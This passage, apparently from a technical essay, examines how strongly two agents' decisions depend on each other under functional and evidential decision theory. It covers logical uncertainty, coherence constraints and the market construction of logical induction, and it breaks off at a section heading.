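This calculation suits a faulty machine, because logic alone does not determine when the fault will occur. It suits an imperfect model less well, because a model is also a program, and an agent who knows the program, its input and all logic is no longer 1% unsure. The 0.99 remains only if she is ignorant of something about the world, such as which model the predictor uses.

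A predictor's record doesn't establish the degree of dependence either. If 99% of people take only the closed box, a predictor who always expects this will be right 99% of the time. But the box is then full whatever the agent does, so the degree is 0. *Pragmatic FDT* recommends randomised trials to test whether a predictor is tracking the agent's decision process or relying on a superficial correlation.

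Some agents use randomness on purpose. Topper (2020), in *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment*, points out that a deterministic procedure may call for a coin toss, and that two agents with the same procedure may then act differently. If both toss fair coins, an observer who sees one cooperate learns nothing about the other's coin, and the degree between their actions is 0. Their decisions to toss are still fully linked. In the twin dilemma, an agent who supposes that her copy will toss whenever she does should value tossing at $500,500, the average of the four payoffs, and cooperating at $1,000,000. (If each "coin" is really a calculation from a number stored in both machines, the results always match, and logic determines them once the number is known.)

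EDT and FDT give different degrees of dependence when the agent's own machine can fail. Suppose that each machine independently reverses its output one time in ten. FDT supposes different outputs of the shared function, so the degree is still 0.8. EDT conditions on the agent's action, so the degree depends on how sure she is of the function's output. If she thinks the two outputs are equally likely, the degree is 0.64. If she is 99% sure that the function returns "cooperate", the degree is only about 0.07, because if she defected, the most likely explanation would be a fault in her own machine, which is independent of any fault in her copy's.

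### Agreement across inputs

Suppose that an agent's program computes a function f, another player's program computes a different function g, and both receive the same input. The agent knows both functions, including that they return the same answer on 90% of inputs. If she doesn't know the input and considers all inputs equally likely, the probability that the two players agree is 0.9. For someone who also knows the input, it is 0 or 1.

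The 0.9 may look like a partial dependence that survives complete logical knowledge, since the only uncertainty is about the input. But the same rate of agreement is compatible with very different degrees:

| f cooperates on | g differs from f on | q_C | q_D | Degree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of inputs | a fifth of the inputs where f defects | 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 90% of inputs | every input where f defects | 1 | 1 | 0 |
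| 95% of inputs | every input where f defects, and another 5% of all inputs | 0.95 | 1 | −0.05 |

In the second row, g always cooperates, so it agrees with f nine times out of ten without depending on f at all. The 0 or 1 for a known input doesn't measure dependence either, because a match on one input can be an accident.

Even the 0.8 in the first row may not be the kind of dependence FDT needs. EDT can calculate it without any counterpossible, because f defects on half the inputs. But the calculation treats the agent's action as evidence about the input. *Pragmatic FDT* mentions two thermostats from rival firms, which share no circuitry but both switch the heating on below a set temperature. Someone who sees one switch on can infer that it is cold and that the other has probably switched on too. Yet if she forced the first one on by hand, the other would not respond. An FDT agent wants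 to know what g would return if f returned something else on the same input, and she can't learn that from the 0.8.

The post requires only that the two processes match in the behaviour that bears on the decision, but one can define that behaviour as narrowly as one likes. On a single input where both cooperate, the agent's program matches one that always cooperates. The post recommends testing the two processes on a wide variety of inputs and trying to make them diverge, which would distinguish the agent from the unconditional cooperator. Complete knowledge of both functions still doesn't determine how wide that variety should be.

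### Subroutines that only some branches use

Meulemans and colleagues extend the case of identical copies to agents whose policies share a subroutine. How much this sharing matters depends on what the other agent does with the subroutine's output.

Suppose that the agent's program returns whatever a subroutine S recommends. The other program first reads a sensor. On 60% of readings it also returns what S recommends. On 30% it defects without running S, and on 10% it cooperates without running S. The agent knows both programs but not the reading. Then

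q_C = 0.6 + 0.1 = 0.7,

q_D = 0.1,

and the degree is 0.6, which is the probability that the other program takes the branch that uses S. The agent who had not traced a subroutine also arrived at 0.6, but she could have improved on her figure by thinking. This agent has to read the sensor.

The amount of shared code is a poor guide to the degree of dependence. S might make up nearly all of the other program but run on only one reading in a hundred, or it might run every time without its answer affecting the program's output.

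S's answer will often be only one of several inputs to the other program's decision. Suppose the program takes a majority vote between S and two independent sensors, each equally likely to vote for cooperation or defection. S's answer decides the vote only when the sensors disagree, which happens half the time. If S recommends cooperation, the program cooperates unless both sensors vote for defection, so q_C is 0.75. If S recommends defection, the program cooperates only when both sensors vote for cooperation, so q_D is 0.25. The degree is 0.5, even though for any particular pair of readings S's answer either fully determines what the program does or has no effect on it.

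### An average of all-or-nothing cases

The earlier average over four kinds of program extends to inputs, faults and anything else that the agent doesn't know about the world. Let s be a full description of the relevant facts about the world, including which program the other player runs, what input it receives and whether a fault occurs. Given s and a rule for supposing that the agent's program returns something else, logic determines what the other player does on each supposition. The degree within s, written d(s), is therefore 1, 0 or −1. If the agent's choice is no evidence about which s is actual, then

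q_C − q_D = the sum over all s of P(s) × d(s).

The weights P(s) can be credences or chances. The 0.7 for the copy is only a credence, because the other room already contains either the copy or the defecting machine. The one-in-ten fault might be a chance, if it depends on something that nothing settles beforehand, such as radioactive decay. In that case, someone who knew all of logic and every present physical fact would no longer need the 0.7 but would still give the fault a probability of one in ten.

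The condition about evidence matters for EDT. Suppose the other player either always cooperates or always defects, so that d(s) is 0 in both cases. The agent has noticed that people from her town tend to be alike, and she puts q_C at 0.8 and q_D at 0.3. For EDT the degree is 0.5, all of it from what her choice would reveal about the other player's character. FDT puts the degree at 0, for the same reason that it ignores the correlation with termites in the blackmail case. In general, EDT's degree has two parts:

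q_C − q_D = the sum of P(s | C) × d(s) + the sum of [P(s | C) − P(s | D)] × r(s),

where C and D stand for the agent's cooperating and defecting, and r(s) is 1 if the other player would cooperate in s when the agent defects, and 0 otherwise. The first part is an average of all-or-nothing cases, and the second is news about the world.

Meulemans and colleagues use a different measure, the degree of functional similarity. Its average is the mutual information between an agent's policy and its environment, which is how much someone would learn on average about the environment, including other agents, by learning the policy. They stress that the measure depends on the agent's prior beliefs. For an agent and her exact copy, the mutual information is one bit if she thinks cooperating and defecting are equally likely, about 0.08 bits if she is 99% sure that she will cooperate, and zero if she is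 certain. For FDT, the degree of dependence is 1 in all three cases. Mutual information is therefore a good measure of how much she could learn from her own choice, but it can't replace q_C − q_D in deciding whether to cooperate.

### Two known programs on known inputs

An agent who knows all the logic can therefore still have a partial degree of dependence, so the claim that partial degrees always reflect logical ignorance is too broad. But these cases give little support to the view that the computations themselves partly depend on each other, because the partial degrees come from uncertainty about the world, and the dependence is all or nothing once the facts are fixed.

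In a forum comment, Treutlein sketched how all gradation might arise this way. The sketch uses an oracle that is given two algorithms and their situations and reports which joint outputs are counterfactually possible. The correlation would vary smoothly as an agent changed her probabilities for the other agent's algorithm, its situation, or the oracle's report. But for fully specified algorithms and situations, the two would always be either logically identical or not. Only the uncertainty about the oracle's report is logical, so an agent who knew all logic would still be uncertain about the other agent's algorithm and situation.

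Treutlein did not know what the oracle would do in general, and could imagine it implying that humans never correlate with anything. The averaging formula makes this a serious worry. Presumably no two people run exactly the same program, so if d(s) is 0 whenever two programs differ, it is 0 in every case that a person has reason to consider, and the average is also 0.

Avoiding that result requires defining d(s) for programs that are similar but not identical. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) notes that the literature on Newcomb's problem has only informally discussed cooperation with agents that are not exact copies. Suppose two programs differ only in that one makes an extra check before it cooperates. The agent has read both programs, knows both inputs and trusts both machines, so she has no uncertainty about identities, faults or sensors from which a probability could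 come. If she still puts the degree of dependence at 0.6, that fraction must come either from logic she has not worked out or from the weights she gives to different ways of supposing that her program returned something else.

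## Do the rules of coherent belief fix how strongly two computations are linked?

Suppose the 0.6 comes from logic the agent has not worked out. She has read two programs that differ by one check, has run neither, and thinks it 80% likely that they return the same answer. The rules of probability might still require that 80%, since they often fix one probability given others. For example, someone who thinks rain is 30% likely must think a dry day is 70% likely. If the rules fixed the 80% too, then 0.6 would be the correct degree of dependence for anyone in her position, even though it reflects ignorance.

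### Standard coherence leaves nothing uncertain

*Inductive Coherence* (Garrabrant, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2016) gives the usual definition of a coherent assignment of probabilities to the sentences of a formal theory such as arithmetic. Every theorem gets probability 1. If the theory proves that two sentences are not both true, the probability that one or the other is true is the sum of their probabilities. So a sentence is always at least as probable as any sentence that implies it.

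The rule about theorems already excludes the agent's 80%. When a program halts, a step-by-step record of its run amounts to a proof of what it returned. "These two programs return the same answer" is therefore either a theorem or the negation of one, so a coherent agent gives it probability 1 or 0. The logician Haim Gaifman showed in 1964 that every coherent assignment is a weighted mixture of complete theories, each of which settles every sentence without contradicting the axioms. A coherent agent can therefore be uncertain only about sentences that the axioms neither prove nor refute, and these never include a statement of what a halting program returns.

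The best-known defence of these rules is an argument about betting. A Dutch book is a set of bets that an agent would accept given her probabilities but that together lose her money whatever happens. Suppose she thinks it 50% likely that the other program returns "cooperate", so she will pay 49 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it does. The program in fact returns "defect", so the ticket pays nothing in any logically possible world and she is certain to lose her 49 cents. A bookie could find this bet just by running the program first. Garrabrant and colleagues credit Ellery Eells with pointing out in 1990 that counting such bets as Dutch books makes the standard implausibly strict, since only a logically omniscient agent could meet it.

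Others had noticed the problem earlier. I. J. Good proposed in 1950 that limited reasoners should only have to meet a weaker form of coherence. In 1967 Leonard Savage asked for an extension of probability theory that would account for the effort of thinking. Garrabrant and colleagues also credit Savage with the idea that a reasoner who cannot calculate a remote digit of pi should think it about 10% likely to be a 7.

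### Coherence over the worlds not yet ruled out

Also in 1967, the philosopher Ian Hacking found a way to keep the betting argument without requiring omniscience. On this view, an agent is irrational if she accepts bets that lose in every possible world, so the argument's force depends on which worlds count as possible. Hacking proposed counting any world the agent has not yet ruled out by observation, reasoning or anything else.

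Pettigrew (2020), in *Logical ignorance and logical learning*, defends this choice by considering what we can reasonably require of someone with a limited view. If only the actual world counted, anyone whose decision turned out badly would be irrational. Counting all and only the logically possible worlds is still too harsh. A first-year student who is about to test the formula (((p → q) → p) → p) with a truth table is not irrational to doubt it, even though it is true in every logically possible world. She would be irrational only if she chose an option that did worse than some other option in every world she has not ruled out.

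With this change, the betting argument supports a rule that Pettigrew calls Personal Probabilism. A person's credence in a sentence is how probable she takes it to be. Her credences satisfy the rule if the open worlds can be given weights of zero or more, adding up to 1, so that her credence in each sentence equals the total weight of the worlds where it is true. Pettigrew derives the same rule from an argument about accuracy, in which credences are irrational if another set would be closer to the truth in every open world.

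Pettigrew's example has three sentences, A, B and C, where C is in fact "A or B". For someone who hasn't noticed this, eight worlds are open, one for each way of making the three sentences true or false, and any credences are permitted, even a lower credence in C than in A. Once she notices it, only four worlds remain, and her credence in C must be at least as high as her credence in A and her credence in B, and no higher than their sum. If she then learns that A and B cannot both be true, three worlds remain and her credence in C must equal that sum.

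### Four open combinations

Now apply the rule to the two programs. The agent has run neither and has proved nothing about them, so four combinations of outputs are open. Suppose she gives each program an even chance of cooperating. If m is the probability that the outputs match, the weights must be as follows:

| | Other program cooperates | Other program defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent's program cooperates** | m/2 | (1 − m)/2 |
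| **Agent's program defects** | (1 − m)/2 | m/2 |

Each row and each column adds up to one half, whatever m is. With EDT's conditional probabilities, q_C is therefore m and q_D is 1 − m, so the degree of dependence is 2m − 1, as in the symmetric twin dilemma. No weight is negative for any m from 0 to 1, so all these values are coherent, and the degree can be anything from −1 to 1. The agent's 0.8 for a match gives a degree of 0.6, but she could equally have chosen 0.5, which gives 0, or 0.2, which gives −0.6. She could even treat the programs as exact copies or exact opposites without having proved either.

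Even chances make the range as wide as possible, but other chances don't close it. Let p be the probability that the agent's program cooperates, r the probability that the other one does, and j the probability that both do. Then

q_C − q_D = (j − p × r) / (p × (1 − p)).

Coherence requires only that j be no greater than p or r, and no less than p + r − 1 or 0. If p and r are both 0.9, j can be anywhere from 0.8 to 0.9, and the degree can be anywhere from about −0.11 to 1. If p is 0.5 and r is 0.9, the degree can be anywhere from −0.2 to 0.2. As long as the agent is uncertain about both outputs, the degree can be positive or negative, so coherence does not even determine whether the link favours cooperating.

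What narrows the range is a proof, which may simply be a completed run of one of the programs:

| What the agent has proved | Combinations still open (hers, other's) | Degrees allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | All four | −1 to 1 |
| If her program cooperates, so does the other | Both cooperate; both defect; hers defects, other cooperates | 0 to 1 |
| The programs return the same answer | Both cooperate; both defect | 1 |
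| The programs return opposite answers | One cooperates, the other defects, either way round | −1 |
| The other program cooperates | Both cooperate; hers defects, other cooperates | 0 |

Evidence short of proof does not have this effect. Two programs that share 99% of their lines can still return different answers, so learning that they share those lines rules out none of the four combinations of answers. Most people would raise m on learning this, but coherence doesn't require them to.

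Bringing in more sentences does not by itself fix m, the agent's probability that the two outputs match. Suppose she proves that the outputs match exactly when a certain subroutine returns an even number. If she thinks an even number is 80% likely, coherence requires her to set m to 0.8, but 30% for both would be equally coherent. The rules only relate the two probabilities, so she has to get one of them from somewhere else.

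Pettigrew considers a related objection from the philosopher Sinan Dogramaci, that a standard tied to each person's open worlds requires nothing, because any sentence might be false for all that somebody has worked out. Pettigrew replies that the standard still constrains each individual. He has derived the rule "if p implies q, then not-q implies not-p" so often that he would be irrational to doubt it. This answers Dogramaci, but it depends on reasoning that a person has already done, so the standard requires almost nothing of beliefs about two programs that nobody has analysed.

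### What happens after a discovery

Pettigrew also asks how a person should change her credences when she learns a logical fact. If she already had a credence in that fact, she should conditionalise, which means giving zero weight to the worlds where it is false and scaling up the other weights so that they add up to 1.

Suppose the agent gives each program an even chance of cooperating and then proves that if her program cooperates, so does the other. With m at 0.8, the three surviving weights are 0.4, 0.4 and 0.1. Rescaling them to sum to 1 keeps their proportions the same, so q_C becomes 1, q_D stays at 0.2 and the degree rises from 0.6 to 0.8. If she had started with m at 0.2, the same proof would have raised the degree from −0.6 to 0.2. In general, the degree after the proof equals her original m, so it still depends on an arbitrary choice.

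Sometimes a person learns something she had never assigned a credence to. The reader who noticed that C meant "A or B" had credences in A, B and C, but not in the claim that C had that meaning. Pettigrew recommends superconditioning for such cases, in which the person finds weights on the open worlds that reproduce her present credences, removes the worlds she has ruled out, and scales up the remaining weights.

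The weights need not be unique. Suppose the agent has given each program an even chance of cooperating but has never considered whether their outputs match. Every m from 0 to 1 fits her two credences. If she makes the same discovery as before, her new credence should be m/(1 + m) that her own program cooperates and 1/(1 + m) that the other does. These are 1/3 and 2/3 if m is 0.5, and 1/6 and 5/6 if m is 0.2. Both updates obey the rule, because it requires only that some set of weights fit.

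### When should the agent think harder?

Pettigrew uses a theorem about the value of information, published by Good in 1967, to argue that this lenient standard does not excuse people who never reason. By her current credences, a person can expect to do at least as well by getting free information before choosing as by choosing now, and better if the information might change her choice. Reasoning takes effort, so she should do it when the expected gain outweighs the effort. A logician therefore has less excuse than a beginner for doubting a simple formula, because the logician can check it with hardly any effort.

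In the original twin dilemma, where mutual cooperation pays $1,000,000, suppose the agent thinks it 80% likely that the other program acts like a copy of hers and 20% likely that it does the opposite. If she chooses now, she should cooperate, which is worth $800,000 in expectation. If she first finds out which it is, she can cooperate with a copy and get $1,000,000, or defect against an opposite and get $1,001,000. That is worth

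0.8 × $1,000,000 + 0.2 × $1,001,000 = $1,000,200,

so she should trace the code if this costs her less than $200,200. But if she had put the probability of a copy at 99.9%, tracing would be worth only $1,001 to her. At 100% it would be worth nothing, even if she had no proof and was wrong. The theorem measures the benefit of thinking by the very credence that is in doubt, so it can't be relied on to correct a bad one.

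Pettigrew says that an option is mandatory if it does best on every set of weights that fits a person's credences. Neither cooperating nor defecting passes this test for an agent who has given each program an even chance and has no view about whether they match. Cooperating does better if m, the weight on a match, is 0.9, and defecting does better if m is 0.1. She also doesn't have to trace the code if doing so has any downside, because one of the permitted sets of weights has m at 1.

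For an agent with no limits on computation or memory, reasoning costs nothing, and Pettigrew concludes that such an agent must be logically omniscient. She need not know everything about the world, because observation can still be costly. Good's theorem has a version for accuracy, on which free information is worth having whenever it might change her credences, even if no decision depends on it. So an ideal agent may not rest with a degree of 0.6 that comes from an untraced subroutine, whereas a limited agent may. (The conclusion needs one more assumption. An agent who is already certain of a logical falsehood expects to gain nothing by checking it, however cheap the check.)

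### Elga and Rayo's divided agents

Personal Probabilism allows an agent to miss even simple inferences. Suppose the agent has proved that her program returns whatever a third program returns, and has proved the same about the other player's program, but has not put the two proofs together. Pettigrew's worlds need not respect the inference she hasn't made, so a world where the two programs return different outputs can remain possible for her, and she can still treat the programs as linked to any degree.

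Elga and Rayo (2021), in *Fragmentation and logical omniscience*, want a decision theory that demands more than this but less than logical omniscience. In their opening case, Professor Moriarty will set off a bomb unless Watson solves a hard logic problem by noon. With seconds to go, Watson learns that Moriarty has left the answer on a note within easy reach. Watson should clearly be allowed to look. But on standard decision theory, he is already certain of the answer, so even the small effort of looking would be wasted.

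If the theory dropped coherence, Watson could look at the note, but he could also think "it is sunny and windy" more likely than "it is sunny". Elga and Rayo show that if he has a single set of credences, the theory cannot solve this by requiring him to respect obvious implications and leaving him free about the rest. A long and difficult proof can be a chain of sentences in which each obviously implies the next. His credence must not fall at any step, so he must be at least as confident of the last sentence as of the first, even though the first does not obviously imply the last.

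They solve this by giving one person several probability functions, each coherent and each tied to a type of situation in which she may have to choose. For example, someone who can spell "dreamt" when writing an essay may still fail to think of it when she needs a word ending in "mt" for a crossword. She should act on the function for her current situation, and that function must respect the simple logical relations among the sentences she is attending to.

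On this account, thinking means shifting attention. Moriarty offers Watson a £5 bet that pays £100 if a long and complicated sentence is true. The sentence is a contradiction, but Watson can't see this at a glance. He attends to its parts one after another, each time conditionalising on how those parts fit together. Eventually he can tell that the sentence is false, and he declines the bet. He should choose what to attend to next by expected utility, as he would choose anything else. Elga and Rayo acknowledge that this threatens a regress, since deciding what to think about also takes thought.

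The agent with the two proofs does better under this theory, because she must draw the conclusion once she attends to the relevant sentences together. But attending to sentences together can't reveal a relation that isn't obvious. An example about cards, which Elga and Rayo credit to Dogramaci, shows how little the local rules supply. If someone gives probability 4/52 to an ace, 13/52 to a heart and 1/52 to the ace of hearts, the rules require her to give exactly 16/52 to "an ace or a heart". But she gets the 1/52 from knowing what is in the pack, not from the rules. The corresponding figure for the two programs is the probability that both cooperate, and the agent has no comparable knowledge from which to get it.

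Dividing the agent can even give her more than one degree of dependence. She might put m at 0.9 while she is thinking about a subroutine that both programs use, and at 0.5 at other times. Her degree is then 0.8 in the first situation and 0 in the second. If mutual defection pays $400,000, cooperating requires a degree above 0.4, so she should cooperate in the first situation and defect in the second.

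Keeping a single set of credences has its own drawback, which Elga and Rayo illustrate with a pianist. She can describe one finger of her left hand as the second from the left or as the fourth from the right. If her credences are attached to sentences and need not be coherent, using that finger may have a different expected value under each description. Degrees of dependence have the same problem. Suppose the agent knows that the other player runs the program printed on page 12 of a manual, but hasn't noticed that it is also her own program. The degree of dependence is 1 if she describes her option as "the program on page 12 cooperates", but it may be 0 if she describes it as "my program cooperates".

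### Choosing a starting distribution

If coherence permits too many assignments, one could try to pick the best one. By Gaifman's theorem, a coherent assignment is a mixture of complete theories, but the theorem does not determine the weights. Gaifman also proposed a condition that would restrict the weights. A reasoner's confidence in a true general statement should approach certainty as the instances she has checked come to include them all.

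This condition concerns evidence that an agent might well have about two programs. She could test the general statement "These programs return the same answer on every input" on a million inputs. But the condition constrains only where her confidence ends up, so it permits any probability after the millionth test.

In 2013, Marcus Hutter and colleagues defined a distribution over logical sentences that satisfies Gaifman's condition and avoids extreme beliefs that have no basis in proof. Will Sawin and Abram Demski then proved that this distribution has no computable approximation, meaning that no program can produce a series of estimates that eventually settle on its probabilities.

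The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *New report* (2014) gives the more general result behind this. Suppose that a computable method's probabilities approach 1 for every true statement of the form "every number passes this test", and that its limiting probabilities meet some plausible coherence conditions. Then it must give arbitrarily low probabilities to some short true statements of the form "for every number there is another such that the pair passes this test". The claim that there are infinitely many twin primes has this second form. A computable method therefore cannot satisfy both Gaifman's condition and all the others.

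Demski's own proposal, from 2012, gives up Gaifman's condition and is computable in the limit. It builds a complete theory at random, favouring simple sentences. The forum post *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty* describes a variant that samples programs instead of sentences, and Garrabrant and colleagues set out a version of it in *Inductive Coherence*:

1. Start with the axioms of arithmetic.
2. Feed random bits to a universal machine, which is a computer that can run any program, and read whatever it prints as a list of sentences.
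3. If the list is consistent with everything kept so far, keep it. Otherwise discard it.
4. Repeat without end.

A sentence's probability is the chance that it ends up in the resulting theory. A random string starts with a given 20-bit program with probability 2^−20, so a non-contradictory sentence that such a program prints on its own has at least that probability. This favours sentences with short descriptions, but the length of a description depends on the universal machine. On one machine, the shortest program that prints "the outputs match" might be ten bits shorter than the shortest that prints "the outputs differ", and on another machine ten bits longer. Counting only those two programs, the odds of a match are 1,024 to 1 on the first machine and 1 to 1,024 on the second.

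The theory always includes the axioms, so every choice of machine eventually gives the true answer about two programs that halt. Intermediate probabilities appear only before then. At stage n, the computable version uses the first n axioms, reads random strings of 2^n bits and searches for proofs of contradiction up to length 2^n. Until it can refute one of the two answers, both may survive, and how often each survives depends partly on the machine.

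Requiring coherence in the limit does not constrain those early stages. A method could arbitrarily assign a 99% chance to a match until it had run both programs, and then switch to the right answer. Paul Christiano's 2014 proposal has a similar gap. Like Hacking's, it requires a consequence to be at least as probable as its premise only once someone has proved the implication. Garrabrant and colleagues object that this leaves open what the probabilities should be before then.

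*Inductive Coherence* partly fills the gap. It considers endless series of sentences that a program can list quickly, meaning that the time it takes to produce the nth sentence grows no faster than some fixed power of n. Suppose we form triples from three such series by taking the nth sentence from each. If the theory proves that exactly one sentence in every triple is true, the sum of their probabilities must approach 1 as n grows. From this and two simpler conditions, Garrabrant and colleagues prove that if a program can quickly list an endless series of theorems, the method's probabilities for them must approach 1, even when the proofs become too long to find in time. Now suppose an agent faces an endless series of program pairs that provably match, and some program can quickly list the claims that they match. Then m must approach 1 along the series, even though she cannot yet run the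 programs.

But suppose the pairs match only 80% of the time and no quick method can tell which ones will. A good reasoner would presumably set m near 0.8, which is the sort of judgement Savage wanted about the digits of pi. Garrabrant and colleagues have no reason to think an inductively coherent method would do this. Their example is a series of computations that return a one on a tenth of their inputs, where no fast method predicts better than always answering "one-tenth". Logical induction, which Garrabrant published later in 2016 with a partly different group, can learn such frequencies.

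## When does logical induction give a definite degree of dependence?

Logical induction treats a reasoner's probabilities as prices. In the market that Garrabrant and colleagues describe, each sentence of arithmetic has a share worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. A reasoner who thinks it 80% likely that two programs return the same answer must buy or sell shares in that claim at 80 cents. Traders look for mistakes in her prices, and her probabilities satisfy logical induction's standard if no efficient trader can make unlimited money from them while risking only a limited amount.

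The claims can be about other agents. *Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey for mathematicians, turns to logical induction after discussing FairBot, a program that cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate. A FairBot with a limited budget either finds the proof in time or does not, whereas a market price for "the opponent cooperates" can lie anywhere from 0 to 1 and can change while the search for a proof continues. To get a degree of dependence, the agent also needs prices for combinations of claims, such as "both programs cooperate".

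### The rules of the market

Each day a slow theorem prover adds theorems to a public list. On day n, the list might contain every theorem of arithmetic with a proof of at most n characters. The reasoner also publishes new prices for sentences each day. She tries to price each sentence accurately before the prover reaches it, because afterwards anyone can look up the answer.

A trader is a program that takes in the day's number and all prices up to and including that day's, and returns an order. For a net cost of $2.47, it might buy four shares of "1 + 1 = 2" at 90 cents, sell three shares of "1 + 1 ≠ 2" at 5 cents and sell one share of Goldbach's conjecture (that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes) at 98 cents. Traders must run in polynomial time, so the time a trader takes on day n may grow no faster than some fixed power of n. Their orders must also change smoothly as prices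 change, so a trader can't switch abruptly from buying at just under 50 cents to selling at exactly 50.

Many of a trader's shares will be in sentences that the prover has not yet settled. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore value the trader's holdings in every world consistent with the theorems listed so far, where a world assigns true or false to every sentence. A trader exploits the market if these values, across all days and all such worlds, are bounded below but not above.

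Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents forever and a trader buys one share a day. If the prover takes 100 days to list the theorem, the trader first spends nearly $50 on shares that are still worthless in some open world. From day 100 on, every share is worth $1 in every open world, so each new purchase is guaranteed to gain 50 cents. The trader's possible losses never exceed $50 and its gains have no limit, so it exploits the market.

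Traders can also profit from sentences that the prover never settles. Suppose the prover shows that at least one of two sentences is true, without proving either. A trader that has bought ten shares in each, at 20 cents and 30 cents a share, has spent $5 on holdings worth at least $10.

A logical inductor is a sequence of prices that no polynomial-time trader can exploit. This test is easier to pass than the Dutch book test, which a reasoner fails if a bookie wins 49 cents from her by running a program before she does. A logical inductor can lose that bet and many others, but it cannot keep losing forever to a strategy that an efficient program could have followed at limited risk.

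The rule requires a logical inductor's prices to come to reflect every pattern in mathematical facts that an efficient method can detect. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) explains why. If the prices never came to reflect such a pattern, a trader could use the method that detects it to exploit the market.

### How the algorithm finds prices

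It isn't obvious that any prices could pass this test, since there are infinitely many traders and all of them can react to the prices. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that suitable prices exist by giving an algorithm that computes them:

1. List all the efficient traders, by pairing every program with every polynomial time limit. A program that exceeds its limit places no order that day.
2. Make copies of each trader with budgets of $1, $2, $3 and so on. Scale down any order that could cost a copy more than its budget in some open world.
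3. Add all the orders together, giving the kth trader's copy with a budget of b dollars a weight of 2^−(k+b). The tenth trader's $5 copy, for example, has a weight of 1/32,768.
4. Search for prices at which this combined trader can gain at most 2^−n dollars on day n, whichever sentences turn out to be true.

With these weights, the combined trader can lose no more than $2 in total. If any single trader could win without limit, the combined trader could too, because even 1/32,768 of an unlimited gain is unlimited. But the last step keeps the combined trader's total gains below $1/2 + $1/4 + $1/8 + … = $1. So no single trader can win without limit.

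The search in the last step always succeeds because orders change smoothly with prices. Suppose there is only one sentence, priced at p dollars, and two traders. One orders 6 × (0.70 − p) shares and the other orders 3 × (0.40 − p), where a negative number means selling. Together they order 5.4 − 9p shares, which is zero when p is 0.60. At 60 cents the first trader buys 0.6 of a share and the second sells 0.6, so the combined trader gains nothing whether the sentence is true or false.

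With many sentences, all the prices have to balance at once. Garrabrant and colleagues imagine raising each price by the number of shares the combined trader would buy, or lowering it by the number it would sell, without going below 0 or above $1. By Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, because this adjustment is continuous, it leaves at least one set of prices unchanged. At those prices the combined trader buys shares only at $1 and sells them only at 0, so it can't profit from its trades. The algorithm searches for prices that are close enough to these.

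Without smoothness there might be no such prices. For example, suppose a sentence states that its own price today is below 50 cents, and a trader buys it below 50 cents and sells it otherwise. The trader profits at any price, because the sentence is true whenever the trader buys it and false whenever the trader sells it.

### Prices that settle and prices that fit together

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the price of every sentence in a logical inductor converges. If a price kept swinging between 40 and 60 cents, a trader could profit forever by repeatedly buying a share at 40 and selling it at 60. Garrabrant and colleagues also prove that the final prices are coherent, so the price of any claim about what a halting program returns converges to $0 or $1. There is therefore no partial degree of dependence between two such programs at the final prices.

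If there is a partial degree, it has to appear in the earlier prices. To study these, Garrabrant and colleagues take an endless series of sentences and look at the price of the nth sentence on day n. A program must be able to write the sentences down quickly, but working out whether they are true may take far longer. (Nothing special happens on day n. Similar results hold if the market has to price two new sentences a day, or if it has to reach the sentence numbered n² by day n.)

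Some of their results constrain the prices of related sentences. For an endless series of triples of sentences, with exactly one true sentence in each, the sum of the three prices must approach $1, as it must for an inductively coherent method. If the total kept coming to $1.10, a trader could sell one share of each sentence, collect $1.10 and eventually pay out only $1.

The general theorem, called affine provability induction, covers weighted sums of sentences. Suppose an efficient rule supplies the weights for each n, the weights stay within fixed limits, and the nth sum has the same value in every consistent world. Then the same weighted sum of prices on day n must approach that value as n grows. For instance, if exactly three sentences in every group of seven are true, the prices in each group will eventually add up to about $3, even while nobody can tell which three are true. A corresponding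 result holds when the sum has only a lower or an upper limit.

The theorem already determines the degree of dependence for exact copies. Suppose programs A and B each take a number n and return 1 for "cooperate" or 0 for "defect", and they return the same answer on every n. Then "both return 1" is true exactly when "A returns 1" is true, so the gap between their prices shrinks to zero. The price of "A returns 0 and B returns 1" also falls to zero. As long as the price of "A returns 1" stays well away from 0 and $1, q_C tends to 1 and q_D tends to 0, and the degree tends to 1.

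If the programs only usually agree, these relations still leave a wide range of degrees open.

### Frequencies in unpredictable sequences

A theorem about sequences that look random to the traders narrows this range. Garrabrant and colleagues define such sequences using weightings. A weighting gives each sentence a weight from 0 to 1, and the weights must add up to infinity. If every weight is 0 or 1, the weighting picks out an infinite subsequence. An efficient rule must produce the weights, and it may use the market's prices up to and including the current day's, provided that the weights change smoothly with the prices.

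A sequence is pseudorandom with frequency p if the weighted proportion of true sentences tends to p under every such weighting. In symbols,

(w_1 × t_1 + … + w_n × t_n) / (w_1 + … + w_n) tends to p,

where w_i is the weight of the ith sentence and t_i is 1 if that sentence is true and 0 if it is false. Every sentence in the sequence must be one that the prover eventually settles. No allowed rule, then, can pick out a part of the sequence where truths are more or less common than elsewhere. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that, for any such sequence, the price of the nth sentence on day n tends to p.

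The main example uses the digits of pi. The nth sentence in the sequence states that the digit of pi at position Ack(n, n) is a 7. Ack is the Ackermann function, which grows so fast that its values soon have too many digits to write out, so the digits of pi at those positions are far too remote to calculate in time. Each sentence is short and either provable or refutable. If no allowed weighting can pick out the 7s, the price of the nth sentence on day n tends to 10 cents, which corresponds to the probability of 1/10 that Savage wanted a reasoner to give.

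The proof works by building a trader. Suppose p is 0.45 but the price keeps falling below 40 cents. The trader starts buying when the price drops below 42.5 cents, and buys as much as it is allowed once the price is below 40. It never holds more than one share's worth of sentences that it hasn't seen settled, so those shares can't cost it more than $1 in total. Because the prover eventually settles every sentence, the trader can always buy again, and over time it buys an unlimited number of shares.

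The amounts the trader buys are an allowed weighting, since an efficient rule produces them and they vary smoothly with the prices. By the definition of pseudorandomness, the proportion of its shares that pay out $1 therefore tends to 45%. It has paid at most 42.5 cents for each share, so it makes at least 2.5 cents per share on average, and its total profit grows without limit. A logical inductor can't be exploited this way, so its price can't keep falling below 40 cents. By the same argument, with selling in place of buying, the price can't keep rising above 50 cents.

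This trader may have to wait an extremely long time for each digit before it can buy again. The theorem establishes what the prices converge to but sets no useful limit on how long they take to converge, which Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge as a drawback.

### Two programs that usually agree

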